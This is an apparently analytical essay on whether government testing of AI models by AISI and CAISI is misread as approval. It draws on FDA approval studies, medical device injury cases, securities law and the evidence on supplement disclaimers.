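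Almost none of the 25 interviewees wanted to use the products, mainly because they thought all e-cigarettes were harmful. A few were sceptical of the FDA or surprised that it would authorise them. The interviews took place on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, which may have made people reluctant to admit an interest in nicotine or a distrust of officials.

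Other experiments found smaller and less consistent effects. Popova and Ling (2014), in *Nonsmokers' responses to new warning labels on smokeless tobacco and electronic cigarettes*, showed advertisements to 483 adults who did not use tobacco. Some carried an "FDA Approved" label, a claim that American law already prohibited for cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. After seeing this label, people lowered their average harm rating for snus, a tobacco pouch placed under the lip, from 7.44 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale. Their ratings of moist snuff and e-cigarettes did not fall. Even the snus result is doubtful, because changes in snus ratings did not differ significantly across the experiment's six groups. The label also did not significantly change how many people asked for a free sample.

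Berg, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of FDA endorsement and modified risk versus exposure messaging*, used a message closer to the language of testing. They showed advertisements for IQOS, a device that heats tobacco, to 1,128 American and 1,094 Israeli adults. One message said that IQOS had completed the FDA's examination of tobacco products and that the FDA had concluded it was a better choice for adult smokers. This message raised by 19% the odds that participants would give a higher rating of their willingness to suggest IQOS to a smoker. They reported no effect on how harmful people thought the product was. Because the message combined an examination with a favourable verdict, the experiment cannot show the effect of mentioning an examination alone.

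High interest in an authorised product is weak evidence that the authorisation increased interest, unless researchers also ask about the product without it. *Intentions to Use FDA-authorized E-cigarettes among Adults Who Smoke Cigarettes* (Chen-Sankey, La Capria and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of 2,612 American smokers were at least somewhat interested in authorised e-cigarettes, but it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of that interest came from the FDA's decision.

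### Doctors and the approved label

Professional buyers should be harder to mislead, since they have training and a duty to look into what they choose. Doctors, for example, choose drugs for their patients, and they can in principle read the FDA's published reviews to see what its staff thought of the evidence for each drug.

Few people can make use of the FDA's drug reviews. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe them as typically hundreds of pages long, badly organised and poorly summarised. Doctors mostly learn about drugs from journal articles and other professional sources, above all the label, which summarises how to use a drug safely and effectively. The manufacturer writes the label and the FDA reviews and approves it, but many doctors and patients assume that the FDA writes it. Schwartz and Woloshin offer no survey to show how common this mistake is, but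 they document what approved labels can leave out. They declared a financial interest as co-founders of a company, Informulary.

The label for Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients, warned that an unapproved higher dose could damage the kidneys, but did not mention that deaths in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose. The FDA's own medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approving a new 23-milligram dose of the dementia drug Aricept because it had not met criteria set in advance for a meaningful benefit. The label did not tell doctors this. The leader of the FDA's review team for the sleeping pill Rozerem had written that its effect was "of marginal clinical significance", and the label omitted that too.

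Drug labels can also give doctors a vaguer account of a risk than regulators had. Regulators had reason to worry that the weight-loss drug Belviq might harm the heart, since similar drugs had done so and a 20% increase in heart valve problems remained possible. The FDA approved it and required a long trial of its effect on the heart. The European regulator judged that its benefits did not outweigh its possible harms. The American label stated only that the drug's effect on cardiovascular illness and death "has not been established". Schwartz and Woloshin observed that this wording leaves out how strong the concern was and that it was about harm.

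A doctor who relies on such a label may know that FDA approval is a judgement about benefits and harms, but still lack the finding that would have changed the prescription. This problem is different from the one in the public surveys, and teaching doctors what approval means would not solve it.

Companies that buy AI models similarly depend on system cards, which the developer writes. A careful buyer could have learned of AISI's jailbreak from Fable's card, but not from Anthropic's statement three days later. Checking is also harder than with drugs, because a determined doctor can read the FDA's review, but Anthropic's customers could not read CAISI's assessment of Fable's safeguards.

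A large bank or hospital can run its own tests on an AI model before buying it, which a single doctor cannot do with a drug. The evidence on doctors therefore applies best to smaller firms, which mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them.

### Whom Americans trust to judge an AI model

A government's name can make a company's product more credible only if people trust the government more than the company. A June 2026 poll suggests that Americans who have an opinion tend to. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults while Fable and Mythos were offline on the government's orders, and asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. According to *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

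Verasight's presentation makes the public look more decided than it was. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) announced that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, but left out the 56% who had no opinion. Verasight's later summary includes them but describes the 30% who chose the government and the 14% who chose Anthropic as shares of "the rest". The three figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all adults. About two-thirds of the people who had an opinion chose the government.

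Republicans, whose party held the White House, favoured the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Verasight reports that Democrats also trusted the government more, despite the political dispute. The public was suspicious of the wider industry too: 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. A developer therefore has something to gain from mentioning a government test.

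But Verasight asked its question just after the government had taken the model off the market. People who sided with the government were supporting a restriction, so their answers do not show that they would have trusted its approval as much. Some may also have distrusted both sides and picked the one they distrusted less. The question did not mention CAISI or its tests, so respondents could have been thinking of the president, the Commerce Department or the government in general.

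### People who do not notice or do not trust

Official involvement can reassure people only if they know about it, and many do not. Nine years after the FDA gained authority over tobacco, Osman, Kowitt and colleagues (2018) still described public awareness of this as limited. *Attitudes towards Potential New Tobacco Control Regulations among U.S. Adults* put average knowledge of the FDA's role at 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 3. If many people don't know what the FDA does about a product as familiar as cigarettes, even more probably don't know which AI models CAISI has tested.

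This problem tends not to show up in experiments because researchers give participants the message directly. The 40% who took an FDA authorisation as a sign of safety had just been asked about it. Outside an experiment, many of them would never have heard of the authorisation.

Distrust limits the effect further. In June 2021, 69% of adults told KFF that they trusted the FDA for reliable information about COVID-19 vaccines. The figure was 79% among vaccinated adults, 51% among the unvaccinated, and 37% among those who said they would definitely not get a vaccine. Trust also differed by party, at 83% among Democrats and 56% among Republicans. Official clearance was therefore least likely to reassure the people most reluctant to get vaccinated. Something similar could happen with AI, since the people most worried about a new model may also suspect the government of being too close to the companies.

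These findings are evidence against the idea that a government-tested label sways the public as a whole. They are weaker evidence that the label doesn't sway lawmakers, investors and business customers, who follow AI news more closely and are more likely to see it.

### What carries over to a label without a standard

AI testing has no formal mark and no standard that a model must meet, but the lack of a mark probably does little to prevent misreading. In Wackowski and colleagues' experiment, a news story affected how harmful adults thought the product was, even though the advertisement beside it carried no stamp or logo. The smokers whom Fix and colleagues surveyed had assumed, without prompting from the researchers, that an official evaluation had taken place.

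People may treat government testing as clearance even when it applies no standard. Most Americans in 2021 did not know which standard the COVID-19 vaccines had met, and the young adults in La Capria and colleagues' interviews judged authorised e-cigarettes safe while admitting that they did not understand the process. People who never look up the standard behind a clearance will not notice when there is none. This is an inference from other products, but the same lack of knowledge appeared with both.

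The size of the effect carries over much less well to AI testing. The 39% and 25% in the drug trial, and the 40% in the e-cigarette experiment, all concern decisions by a famous agency that can keep products off the market. "Approved" and "authorised" mean that a product has permission, whereas "tested" means only that someone examined it, whatever the result. The IQOS message came closest to that wording of those studied, and its effect was small even though it added a favourable conclusion. A bare statement that AISI or CAISI tested a model would probably mislead fewer people than a statement that the FDA authorised a product. The evidence on authorisation applies more directly when officials give a model a "green light", as Axios reported of GPT-5.6.

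The weak effects on behaviour are also less reassuring for AI than they appear, because the danger from a model falls mostly on people other than its user. People decide whether to use an e-cigarette or get a vaccine largely by what it will do to them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has little personal reason to care whether it would also help a stranger attack a computer network. So what matters is whether the public tolerates the release, and a mistaken belief that the model is safe could increase that tolerance without changing anyone's choice of chatbot.

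## How courts treat regulatory clearance in injury cases

Jurors come from the same public that overrates drug approval, so a company facing an injury suit has good reason to tell them that a regulator let its product onto the market. If that works, official involvement not only reassures customers but also helps the company avoid paying people its product harmed. American judges have dealt with this problem for decades, especially in medical device cases. The FDA clears some devices after a light review and approves others after a demanding one, and courts have had to decide how much weight to give each.

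### Evidence of care, but not proof

A company that obeyed a safety regulation can usually tell the jury so, and jurors may give that weight, but they can still find that the product's design was defective. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin, 2024) describes this as the traditional rule. Section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of American law on injuries from products, takes the same position.

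Courts treat breaking a safety regulation as negligence in itself, but they treat obeying one as only some evidence of care. They do so because they take regulations to set a minimum level of safety, according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article. A manufacturer that knows of a danger the regulator missed may have to do more than the regulation requires. Critics of tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, wanted compliance to count for more, but the Restatement's drafters rejected the change.

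Wittlin separates three things that compliance might prove. It might show that the company behaved reasonably. It might serve as the agency's expert opinion that the product is not unreasonably dangerous. Or it might support a specific fact on which the agency based its decision. Wittlin thinks the idea of the agency as expert best explains why most courts admit the evidence, but sees problems with it. It makes sense only if jurors are legally supposed to defer to somebody else's weighing of risks and benefits, and only if they can tell how much the agency's view is worth.

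Some states could therefore reasonably exclude evidence of compliance altogether, and Pennsylvania does. In December 2023, Justice Mundy (2023) announced the state supreme court's judgment that evidence of compliance with government and industry safety standards remains inadmissible in products liability cases. Pennsylvania applies strict liability, under which a company must pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was, so evidence of that care is mostly irrelevant. Wittlin places Pennsylvania in a clear minority of states.

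Preemption is a much stronger defence than compliance. Most injury suits rest on state law, which federal law overrides when the two conflict. Compliance is one fact among many for the jury to weigh, while a successful preemption defence defeats the claim before any jury considers whether the product was dangerous.

### Light and demanding review of medical devices

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The manufacturer, Medtronic, had brought the lead to market in 1982 through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA checks whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The federal law on medical devices forbids states to impose any "requirement" on a device that differs from, or adds to,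 the federal ones. When Lohr sued, Medtronic argued that this provision barred her suit.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, Justice Stevens (1996) wrote for the Supreme Court that FDA clearance did not block Lohr's claim of negligent design. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full premarket approval. The shorter review compared the new device with an older one that might itself be dangerous, so a finding of equivalence gave the public little protection. The FDA had not required Medtronic's pacemaker lead "to take any particular form for any particular reason", but had simply allowed the company to sell it. In its letter to Medtronic, the agency had warned that clearance was not approval. Lohr's claim did not conflict with federal law because federal law had imposed no requirement on the design.

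Twelve years later Medtronic won a case about a catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The catheter had received premarket approval in 1994. To get this approval, a manufacturer submits everything it knows about a device's safety, and the FDA can demand more data, consult outside experts, impose conditions or refuse. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, so it may approve a very risky device for patients with no better option. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to make changes that affect safety.

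In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), Justice Scalia wrote that premarket approval "*is* federal safety review", not an exemption from it. The FDA had approved one design, and a jury that called it defective would be imposing a different requirement. The court therefore held that the statute barred the Riegels' claims. The vote was eight to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's case summary, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. *Lohr* had left patients free to sue under state rules that match the federal ones, so a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's requirements may still be liable.

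Both products were legally on sale with the FDA's permission, but the legal protection depended on how closely the agency had examined the device and what it had required. Closer review brought stronger protection, which is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if the charge of legitimation were right. Few devices get the closer review. In 2005 the FDA gave premarket approval to 32 devices and let 3,148 onto the market through 510(k).

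### Whether jurors hear about light review

*Lohr* allowed patients to sue the makers of 510(k) devices, but did not decide whether jurors should learn that the FDA had cleared the devices. Roberts (2013), a lawyer at a commercial firm, explains in *The FDA's 510(k) Approval Process in Medical-Device Litigation* that defence lawyers ideally want jurors to treat clearance as society's stamp of approval. Plaintiffs' lawyers fear that jurors will give clearance considerable weight without realising how light the review was.

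Roberts describes two 2013 trials over the same DePuy metal hip implant. In March, a Los Angeles jury that heard nothing about the implant's 510(k) clearance awarded the patient $8.3 million. In April, a Chicago jury heard a former FDA official testify that DePuy had complied thoroughly with the 510(k) process, and it found for the company. Roberts thinks the clearance evidence played some part but surely did not decide the cases alone, since the jurors heard weeks of testimony on other matters, including each patient's medical history. We cannot tell from two trials with different patients and jurors how much the evidence mattered. Isolating its effect would require an experiment that gave mock juries the same case with and without it.

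Judges have had to act on their own estimate of what jurors would do. Federal Rule of Evidence 402 bars irrelevant evidence, and Rule 403 lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value.

#### The mesh cases

The largest test came in more than 70,000 cases over pelvic mesh, a plastic net that surgeons implanted to hold sagging organs in place. Donna Cisson received a mesh made by C. R. Bard in 2009 and suffered lasting pain. In 2013 a jury awarded her $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Hers was the first verdict in the litigation, so the judge's decision to exclude Bard's 510(k) evidence mattered far beyond her suit.

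The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc* (2016). Bard had planned to describe the FDA's review as thorough and robust. Cisson would have replied that this wildly exaggerated the process and that Bard had not told the FDA everything it should have. The trial judge foresaw a "mini-trial" about the FDA, with hours or days of expert testimony, after which jurors might "erroneously conclude that regulatory compliance proved product safety". The appeals judges agreed, writing that clearance might have some slight bearing on safety but "does not say very much that is specific". The court upheld a similar exclusion in *Huskey v. Ethicon, Inc* (2017), another mesh case.

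The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Florida, went further. Four women had each won more than $6 million from Boston Scientific over its mesh. In *Amal Eghnayem, et al v. BSX*, Judge Marcus (2017) wrote that the trial judge could properly treat 510(k) clearance as irrelevant to whether the product was safe. He added that even if clearance were relevant, jurors might have thought the case was about obeying federal rules rather than the company's duties under state law. Boston Scientific suggested that a jury instruction would solve this, but the court replied that this option did not "come close to tipping the scale".

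In *Kaiser et al v. Johnson & Johnson et al*, an Indiana suit over a mesh called Prolift, the device's history made the case for exclusion even stronger. The trial judge, like the one in *Cisson*, kept out the 510(k) evidence. The jury awarded $10 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive damages to $10 million. On appeal, the judges noted that the FDA had cleared Prolift as equivalent to earlier meshes, which it had cleared as equivalent to still earlier ones. The chain began with surgical meshes that the FDA had warned came without a reasonable assurance of safety. Prolift's makers had told the agency only that their product had the same technological characteristics as its predecessors, not that it was as safe.

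Lawyers for manufacturers object that these courts rely on an outdated view of the FDA. Yeary (2016), writing on a blog by defence lawyers, complained that *Cisson* ignored changes to the clearance process since *Lohr*. FDA guidance from 2014 describes safety and effectiveness as the principles behind every finding of equivalence, and many newer devices claim equivalence to products introduced after 1976. Yeary found it hard to see how merely mentioning such a process to a jury could be prejudicial. Correia (2023) is more moderate in *The Relevance of FDA Regulation in Medical Device Product Defect Cases*, agreeing that the process can overwhelm jurors. But Correia would have judges control how lawyers present it rather than exclude it, because exclusion deprives the jury of important information.

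The objection has some force against *Lohr*'s description of 510(k) as a comparison with pre-1976 devices. The court in *Eghnayem* never considered it properly because Boston Scientific raised the point about newer reference devices too late. But the objection fails where judges examine a device's actual history and find no real safety review anywhere in it, as in *Kaiser*. The Fourth Circuit had also considered the 2014 guidance, and answered that jurors can learn little about whether a particular product is safe from an agency's general statement about its process.

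Recall figures do not settle how good the 510(k) process is. Roberts cites one study in which 510(k) devices accounted for 71% of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, and another in which only 0.2% of 510(k) devices faced such a recall. Critics use the first figure and defenders the second, but both can be true. In 2005, about 99% of the devices that went through either 510(k) or premarket approval used 510(k), so 71% of recalls is less than its share. This does not show that lighter review works better, because the devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with.

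#### The filter cases

Bard had more success with another product, a filter that sits in the body's largest vein and catches blood clots before they reach the heart or lungs. Sherr-Una Booker sued after her filter fractured, and the District of Arizona, which was handling thousands of similar suits, chose hers as one of several test cases. She asked the judge to exclude evidence of the filter's 510(k) clearance, and in January 2018 he refused. According to Mealey's *510(k) 'Defense' Will Be Allowed In Bard IVC Filter Bellwether Trial* (2018), he said he would put the evidence in context and would not let Bard use it to show that the FDA had approved the device.

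When a company cites regulatory clearance in its defense, the jury may also hear facts the regulator did not know. The FDA had cleared Booker's filter, the G2, as equivalent to an older Bard filter called the Recovery. Bard was expected to argue that it had tracked the Recovery's problems, reported them to the FDA and fixed them in the G2. The judge thought it "only fair" that the plaintiffs could then try to prove the Recovery was more hazardous than Bard had admitted, according to *Evidence of Earlier Device Problems OK in Clot Filter Trial*, a legal trade journal report. In an order that March, the District of Arizona (2018) held that evidence of the older filter moving inside patients' bodies was relevant to the design claim and to rebutting Bard's argument about clearance.

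A second federal judge admitted evidence of the G2 filter's FDA clearance in August 2020. HarrisMartin's *Pa. Federal Judge Allows FDA Clearance Evidence to be Presented* (2020) reports that she considered it relevant to whether Bard had taken reasonable steps in bringing the filter to market. It can be fair to admit clearance as evidence of a company's conduct even if the FDA's review revealed little about the product.

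The mesh and filter rulings conflict less than they seem to. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's decision about evidence only if it was clearly unreasonable. *Cisson*, *Eghnayem* and *Kaiser* therefore allow a judge to keep 510(k) clearance from the jury but don't require it. What the jury learns about clearance depends heavily on the judge and on what the company wants to prove.

Whether jurors hear evidence of regulatory clearance also depends on the state. In New Jersey, trial judges excluded it in two mesh cases, and the patients won. A state appeals court threw out both verdicts in 2021. In its decision, published by the New Jersey Courts, it suggested explaining the clearance process to jurors, limiting the time and witnesses spent on it, and banning misleading visual aids. One of the cases then reached the state's highest court. A surgeon in North Carolina had implanted the mesh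 in the patient, Mary McGinnis, according to the New Jersey Courts' account of the appeal. Law360's *510(k) Evidence Should Be Allowed In Pelvic Mesh Trial* (2023) reports that the justices ruled unanimously for Bard, the manufacturer, and found that the evidence had significant value. But according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business group that had backed Bard, the company could use the evidence under North Carolina law, which governed McGinnis's claims for compensation, while a company could not use it against a strict liability claim under New Jersey law.

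Judges mostly do not treat official involvement as proof of safety. Many have refused to let jurors hear about 510(k) clearance because they expect jurors to treat it that way. That expectation fits surveys of what Americans think FDA approval means, but it is only a prediction. Where judges admit the evidence, some jurors may well give it too much weight.

### Statutes that give clearance extra weight

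Legislatures can give a regulator's permission more weight than the common law does. Bexis (2013), another defence-side blogger, counted over a dozen states with statutes that presume, to varying degrees, that products the FDA has allowed onto the market are not defective. This presumption is usually rebuttable, so the jury must assume the product was sound unless the injured person proves otherwise.

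Even then, courts ask what the regulator required. Indiana law presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with applicable government codes, standards or regulations. In *Kaiser*, Prolift's makers argued that 510(k) clearance earned them this presumption. They had not requested a jury instruction on it in time, so the appeals judges could review the point only for obvious error, and they found no such error. The presumption applies only if the government standard addresses the particular risk or defect in the case. Passing the 510(k) process was not enough, because it does not require a device to be designed in any particular way. Boston Scientific had invoked a similar Florida presumption in *Eghnayem*, and Judge Marcus rejected the argument because 510(k) is not a safety regulation.

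New Jersey has a narrower law that protects manufacturers from punitive damages if their device is subject to premarket approval. In *Kaiser*, where New Jersey law governed the punitive damages, the judges refused to extend this protection to 510(k) clearance. Statutes like these can make it much harder for patients to win when an agency has set and applied a real safety standard, but courts have been reluctant to read them as protecting a company that merely went through an official process.

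### What an AI developer could argue

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer, which tells the jury that AISI or CAISI tested the model before release. The device cases give the hospital strong arguments about the value of the government test. But it would face other obstacles, such as persuading the court to apply product liability law to an AI model at all and to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime.

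| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval | Testing by AISI or CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials decide | Whether the device is equivalent to an older one | Whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Nothing binding; they report what they found |
| Can they keep the product off the market? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the maker change the product afterwards? | Major changes need new clearance | Changes affecting safety need permission | Yes |
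| Effect on injury suits | No preemption in *Lohr*; judges often exclude the evidence | Preemption of most claims about safety | Probably no preemption; some value as evidence |

A preemption defense would almost certainly fail. AISI is a British body and cannot override American state law. CAISI's tests are voluntary and impose no requirements on a model's design, so they are a weaker basis for preemption than the 510(k) process in *Lohr*. A developer might argue that it could not satisfy both the government and state law. Prolift's makers tried this in *Kaiser* and lost because they had been free to choose a safer design before seeking clearance, and AI developers keep that freedom throughout testing.

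The June 2026 export controls on Fable complicate this slightly. If officials made a particular safeguard a condition of lifting them, Anthropic could say that the government had required it. That would be closer to a federal requirement than anything CAISI does in its ordinary testing. But no such condition is public, and Trump's executive order of that month explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing. A developer would have trouble persuading a court that the order created the equivalent of premarket approval.

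A statutory presumption like Indiana's would not help much either, since neither institute has set a standard that a model must meet. The test would also have to concern the harm in the case. AISI's attacks on a model's cyber safeguards are somewhat relevant to a suit over the hacking of a hospital, but not to a suit by someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

The developer's best hope is to use the testing as ordinary evidence, and Wittlin's distinctions are useful here. Government testing can be good evidence of reasonable conduct, so a jury deciding whether OpenAI had been careful should probably hear about the repairs it made after AISI's 2025 tests. A test can also support a specific fact, such as that skilled attackers failed to find a universal jailbreak in a certain number of hours.

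Government testing is much weaker as an expert opinion that the model was safe. AISI has said from the start that it does not declare systems safe, so jurors have no such opinion to defer to. Bexis argues that FDA evidence should be admitted because a manufacturer cannot sell its product "until and unless the FDA says 'yes'". No developer needs approval from AISI or CAISI, so even this defence-side argument does not apply to their testing.

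Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers found Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" looks more like an expert opinion. But jurors would need a way to judge how much weight to give it, and CAISI's assessment is not public. If the judge let the company use the statement, the hospital's lawyers would want to know what CAISI tested, for how long and with what results. They might have to argue about a classified process, which would be far more complicated than the mini-trial in *Cisson*.

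Relying on the institutes could also backfire, as the filter litigation shows. If Anthropic told a jury that AISI had tested Fable, the plaintiff could cite the jailbreak AISI found before launch as evidence that Anthropic knew of the weakness. Anthropic could reply that the jailbreak was limited. Such knowledge especially hurts a defendant when jurors consider punitive damages. In *Kaiser*, the jury saw emails in which Prolift's inventors had warned the company about problems with the mesh, and these emails helped justify the punitive award.

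Government testing may therefore increase a developer's legal risk, at least if the developer doesn't fix the flaws that testers find. This counts against the charge that testing without a veto lends legitimacy to releases, because it gives adverse findings some force. It also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer no testing at all.

### Laws that could change the answer

The courts' scepticism holds only where no statute overrides it, and lawmakers are now writing rules for AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer that followed its published practices could tell a jury that it had complied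 with state law. Under the ordinary rule this would count as some evidence of care, but the plaintiff could point out that the developer had largely written the standard itself.

The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further towards official oversight. According to Transformer, CAISI would license and supervise private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If a court treated this as a safety standard, a company could receive a critical audit, ignore it and still claim to have complied. The reasoning in *Kaiser* suggests that courts would resist treating it that way, since a duty to have an auditor does not require a model to be safe in any particular way.

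The draft's preemption clause could matter more. When Transformer wrote about the bill in the summer of 2026, its sponsors had not yet introduced it, and most Democrats considered the clause too broad. People usually discuss such clauses as a way to stop states from passing their own AI laws, but the wording can also affect whether injured people may sue. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court held that the "requirements" a state may not impose on an approved device include the ordinary duties that juries enforce in injury cases. The device statute blocks those duties only where federal law has imposed specific requirements of its own. If Congress barred state "requirements" for AI models without that condition, developers could get the protection Medtronic had for its catheter without anything like the FDA's 1,200 hours of review.

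## Whether qualifying the findings prevents misreading

The simplest reply to the charge that testing lends legitimacy to releases is that AISI and CAISI can state what their results do not show, and that they are not to blame if people still treat a test as a permit. This reply assumes that an explanation can stop people from overrating an official review. Judges in the medical device cases disagreed about whether it can do so for jurors.

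Qualifying the findings prevents misreading only if the qualification reaches the people who hear that the government tested a model, and only if it changes what they conclude.

### What the testers disclaim

AISI has qualified its work from the start. In a February account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, repeated disclaimers from its founding paper that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that it was not responsible for release decisions. It added that its evaluations were not comprehensive safety assessments and that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers.

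Later that year UK AISI gave a different reason for not certifying models, saying the science was still "too nascent" for independent evaluations to provide confident assurance that a system is safe. The February wording ruled out certification as a goal, but this reason applies only until the science matures. Someone who has since read that AISI has tested dozens of models could reasonably suppose that the science is now mature enough.

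In the same article, AISI wrote that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent, and that this supports public confidence. AISI can consistently say this while disclaiming assurance, because a check by somebody with no stake in the product is worth something even if it certifies nothing. But AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results, so readers have little basis for deciding how much confidence its tests should give them.

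The qualification did reach some readers. Four days after AISI published its February account, Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, told members of techUK, a British technology trade body, that AISI did not intend its evaluations as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". But few people read trade briefings, and those who do are unusually attentive. The government's own 2025 press release left the impression that AISI makes sure AI models are safe.

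CAISI is part of NIST, which already has a stronger rule. Manufacturers have long sent instruments to NIST for calibration, and some would like to advertise the results. *Use of results or reports*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), limits a result to the particular item NIST tested, at the time of the test. Customers may not use it to imply that similar items would do as well, that NIST endorses the maker, or that NIST guarantees how the item will perform later. They also may not cite NIST's results in advertising meant to persuade people to buy the product because of those results. Manufacturers may still state truthfully that NIST has calibrated their primary standards.

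Parts of this rule would suit AI well. Limiting each result to one item at one time addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry that a company can change its model after AISI has tested it. The ban on using NIST's results to sell a product covers true statements as well as false ones. If the ban applied to CAISI's work, Anthropic would have had trouble justifying the post on Fable's return, which cited CAISI's researchers in praise of the safeguards.

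It is doubtful that the rule applies. It belongs to regulations on measurement services, the eCFR's *Policies, Services, Procedures, and Fees* (1980), and "the NIST customer" agrees to follow it when referring to calibration and test reports. A developer that lends CAISI a model for testing is not obviously a customer. One paragraph is broader, restricting advertising that mentions any "reports or results furnished by NIST", which on a plain reading could include CAISI's findings. But even if the rule does apply, it names no penalty, so a developer that broke it might risk little more than NIST's disapproval.

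### Rules with penalties

A rule that penalized companies for claiming a tester's endorsement would put the burden on the company, so customers would not have to find the tester's caveat. American securities law has had such a rule since 1933. A company usually has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, and the SEC can issue a stop order if the statement is false or incomplete. Section 23 of the Securities Act, *Unlawful representations* (1933), provides that neither registration nor the absence of a stop order means the SEC has found the statement accurate or "passed upon the merits" of the security. It is unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. The next section of the U.S. Code (1934) covers penalties.

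Section 23 determines what anyone, including a court, may infer from registration, and it restricts what sellers may tell buyers. A similar law for AI could bar developers from presenting a CAISI test to juries or customers as official approval, while still letting them describe the test.

A related federal statute for certain bonds, also headed *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code, bars sellers from implying that the SEC's "failure to act" amounts to approval. This extra phrase would be useful for AI, because a developer might tell customers that CAISI had tested its model and raised no objection. OpenAI came close to this in its statement about official support for the wider launch of GPT-5.6.

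Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 bars sellers from telling buyers that registration means the SEC has approved a security. Congress thought buyers needed this protection even though the SEC can stop a sale. The case for such a rule is stronger when the agency testing an AI model cannot stop its release. Section 23's long life shows that such a rule is workable, but not that investors understand what registration means.

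The main weakness of a no-endorsement rule for AI is that developers seldom claim endorsement. They usually say, truthfully, that AISI or CAISI tested a model. A rule for sellers also doesn't stop journalists from strengthening the wording, or people from assuming without being told that officials have checked a product, as many of the smokers in Fix and colleagues' survey did.

American lawmakers could also try to forbid the true statement, but the First Amendment limits what they can ban in advertising. Courts struck down the FDA's outright ban on health claims with weak scientific support. According to Murphy's working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, those decisions mean the government must allow such claims with a qualification attached, unless it can show that consumers are unable to understand the qualification. By the same logic, a ban on the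 words "tested by CAISI" might survive only if the government could show that a caveat would not work. The evidence on caveats therefore bears on the law as well as on the reply to the charge.

### The supplement disclaimer

Under a 1994 US law, most dietary supplements that make claims about their effects carry the notice "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration", followed by a notice that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. This disclaimer is about as plain as one can be, and it is nearly the opposite of a government-tested label.

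The FDA disclaimer on dietary supplements has little effect on consumers. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed 11 studies of how people respond to it. According to the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people either failed to notice the disclaimer or reported that it did not change their view of the product. In randomised tests, the disclaimer made little difference to what people thought of a product. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product after reading that it had not. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that an agency like the FDA must approve such products as effective before they can be sold.

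Many consumers dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", according to MM+M, a trade magazine on medical marketing. The same review found that a statement of FDA approval did make people think a product was safer. People gave weight to official approval but almost none to a notice that officials had not reviewed the product. This is a problem for AISI, whose caveat also sounds like a legal disclaimer.

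The FDA may soon require the supplement disclaimer less often. In HealthDay's *FDA may reduce how often supplement warnings appear on labels*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb warns that the change could let companies make disclaimers less noticeable. Pharmacy Times' *FDA may relax dietary supplement warning label rules* raises the concern that consumers would be more likely to assume official endorsement. The review indicates that a large share of consumers already assume it, so the change may make less difference than its critics fear.

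There is little evidence that printing disclosures in larger type would be enough to prevent misreading. The FTC commissioned research on a promotional booklet of three pages of testimonials for a supplement, mostly from elderly customers. *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2003) examined whether readers noticed prominent disclosures and whether the wording made any difference. *Disclosure Statements In Testimonial Ads Largely Ineffective*, a report in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet on two FTC-funded studies of such advertisements, describes the disclosures as largely ineffective in helping consumers understand the claims. A general caveat may be too dull to compete with vivid testimonials.

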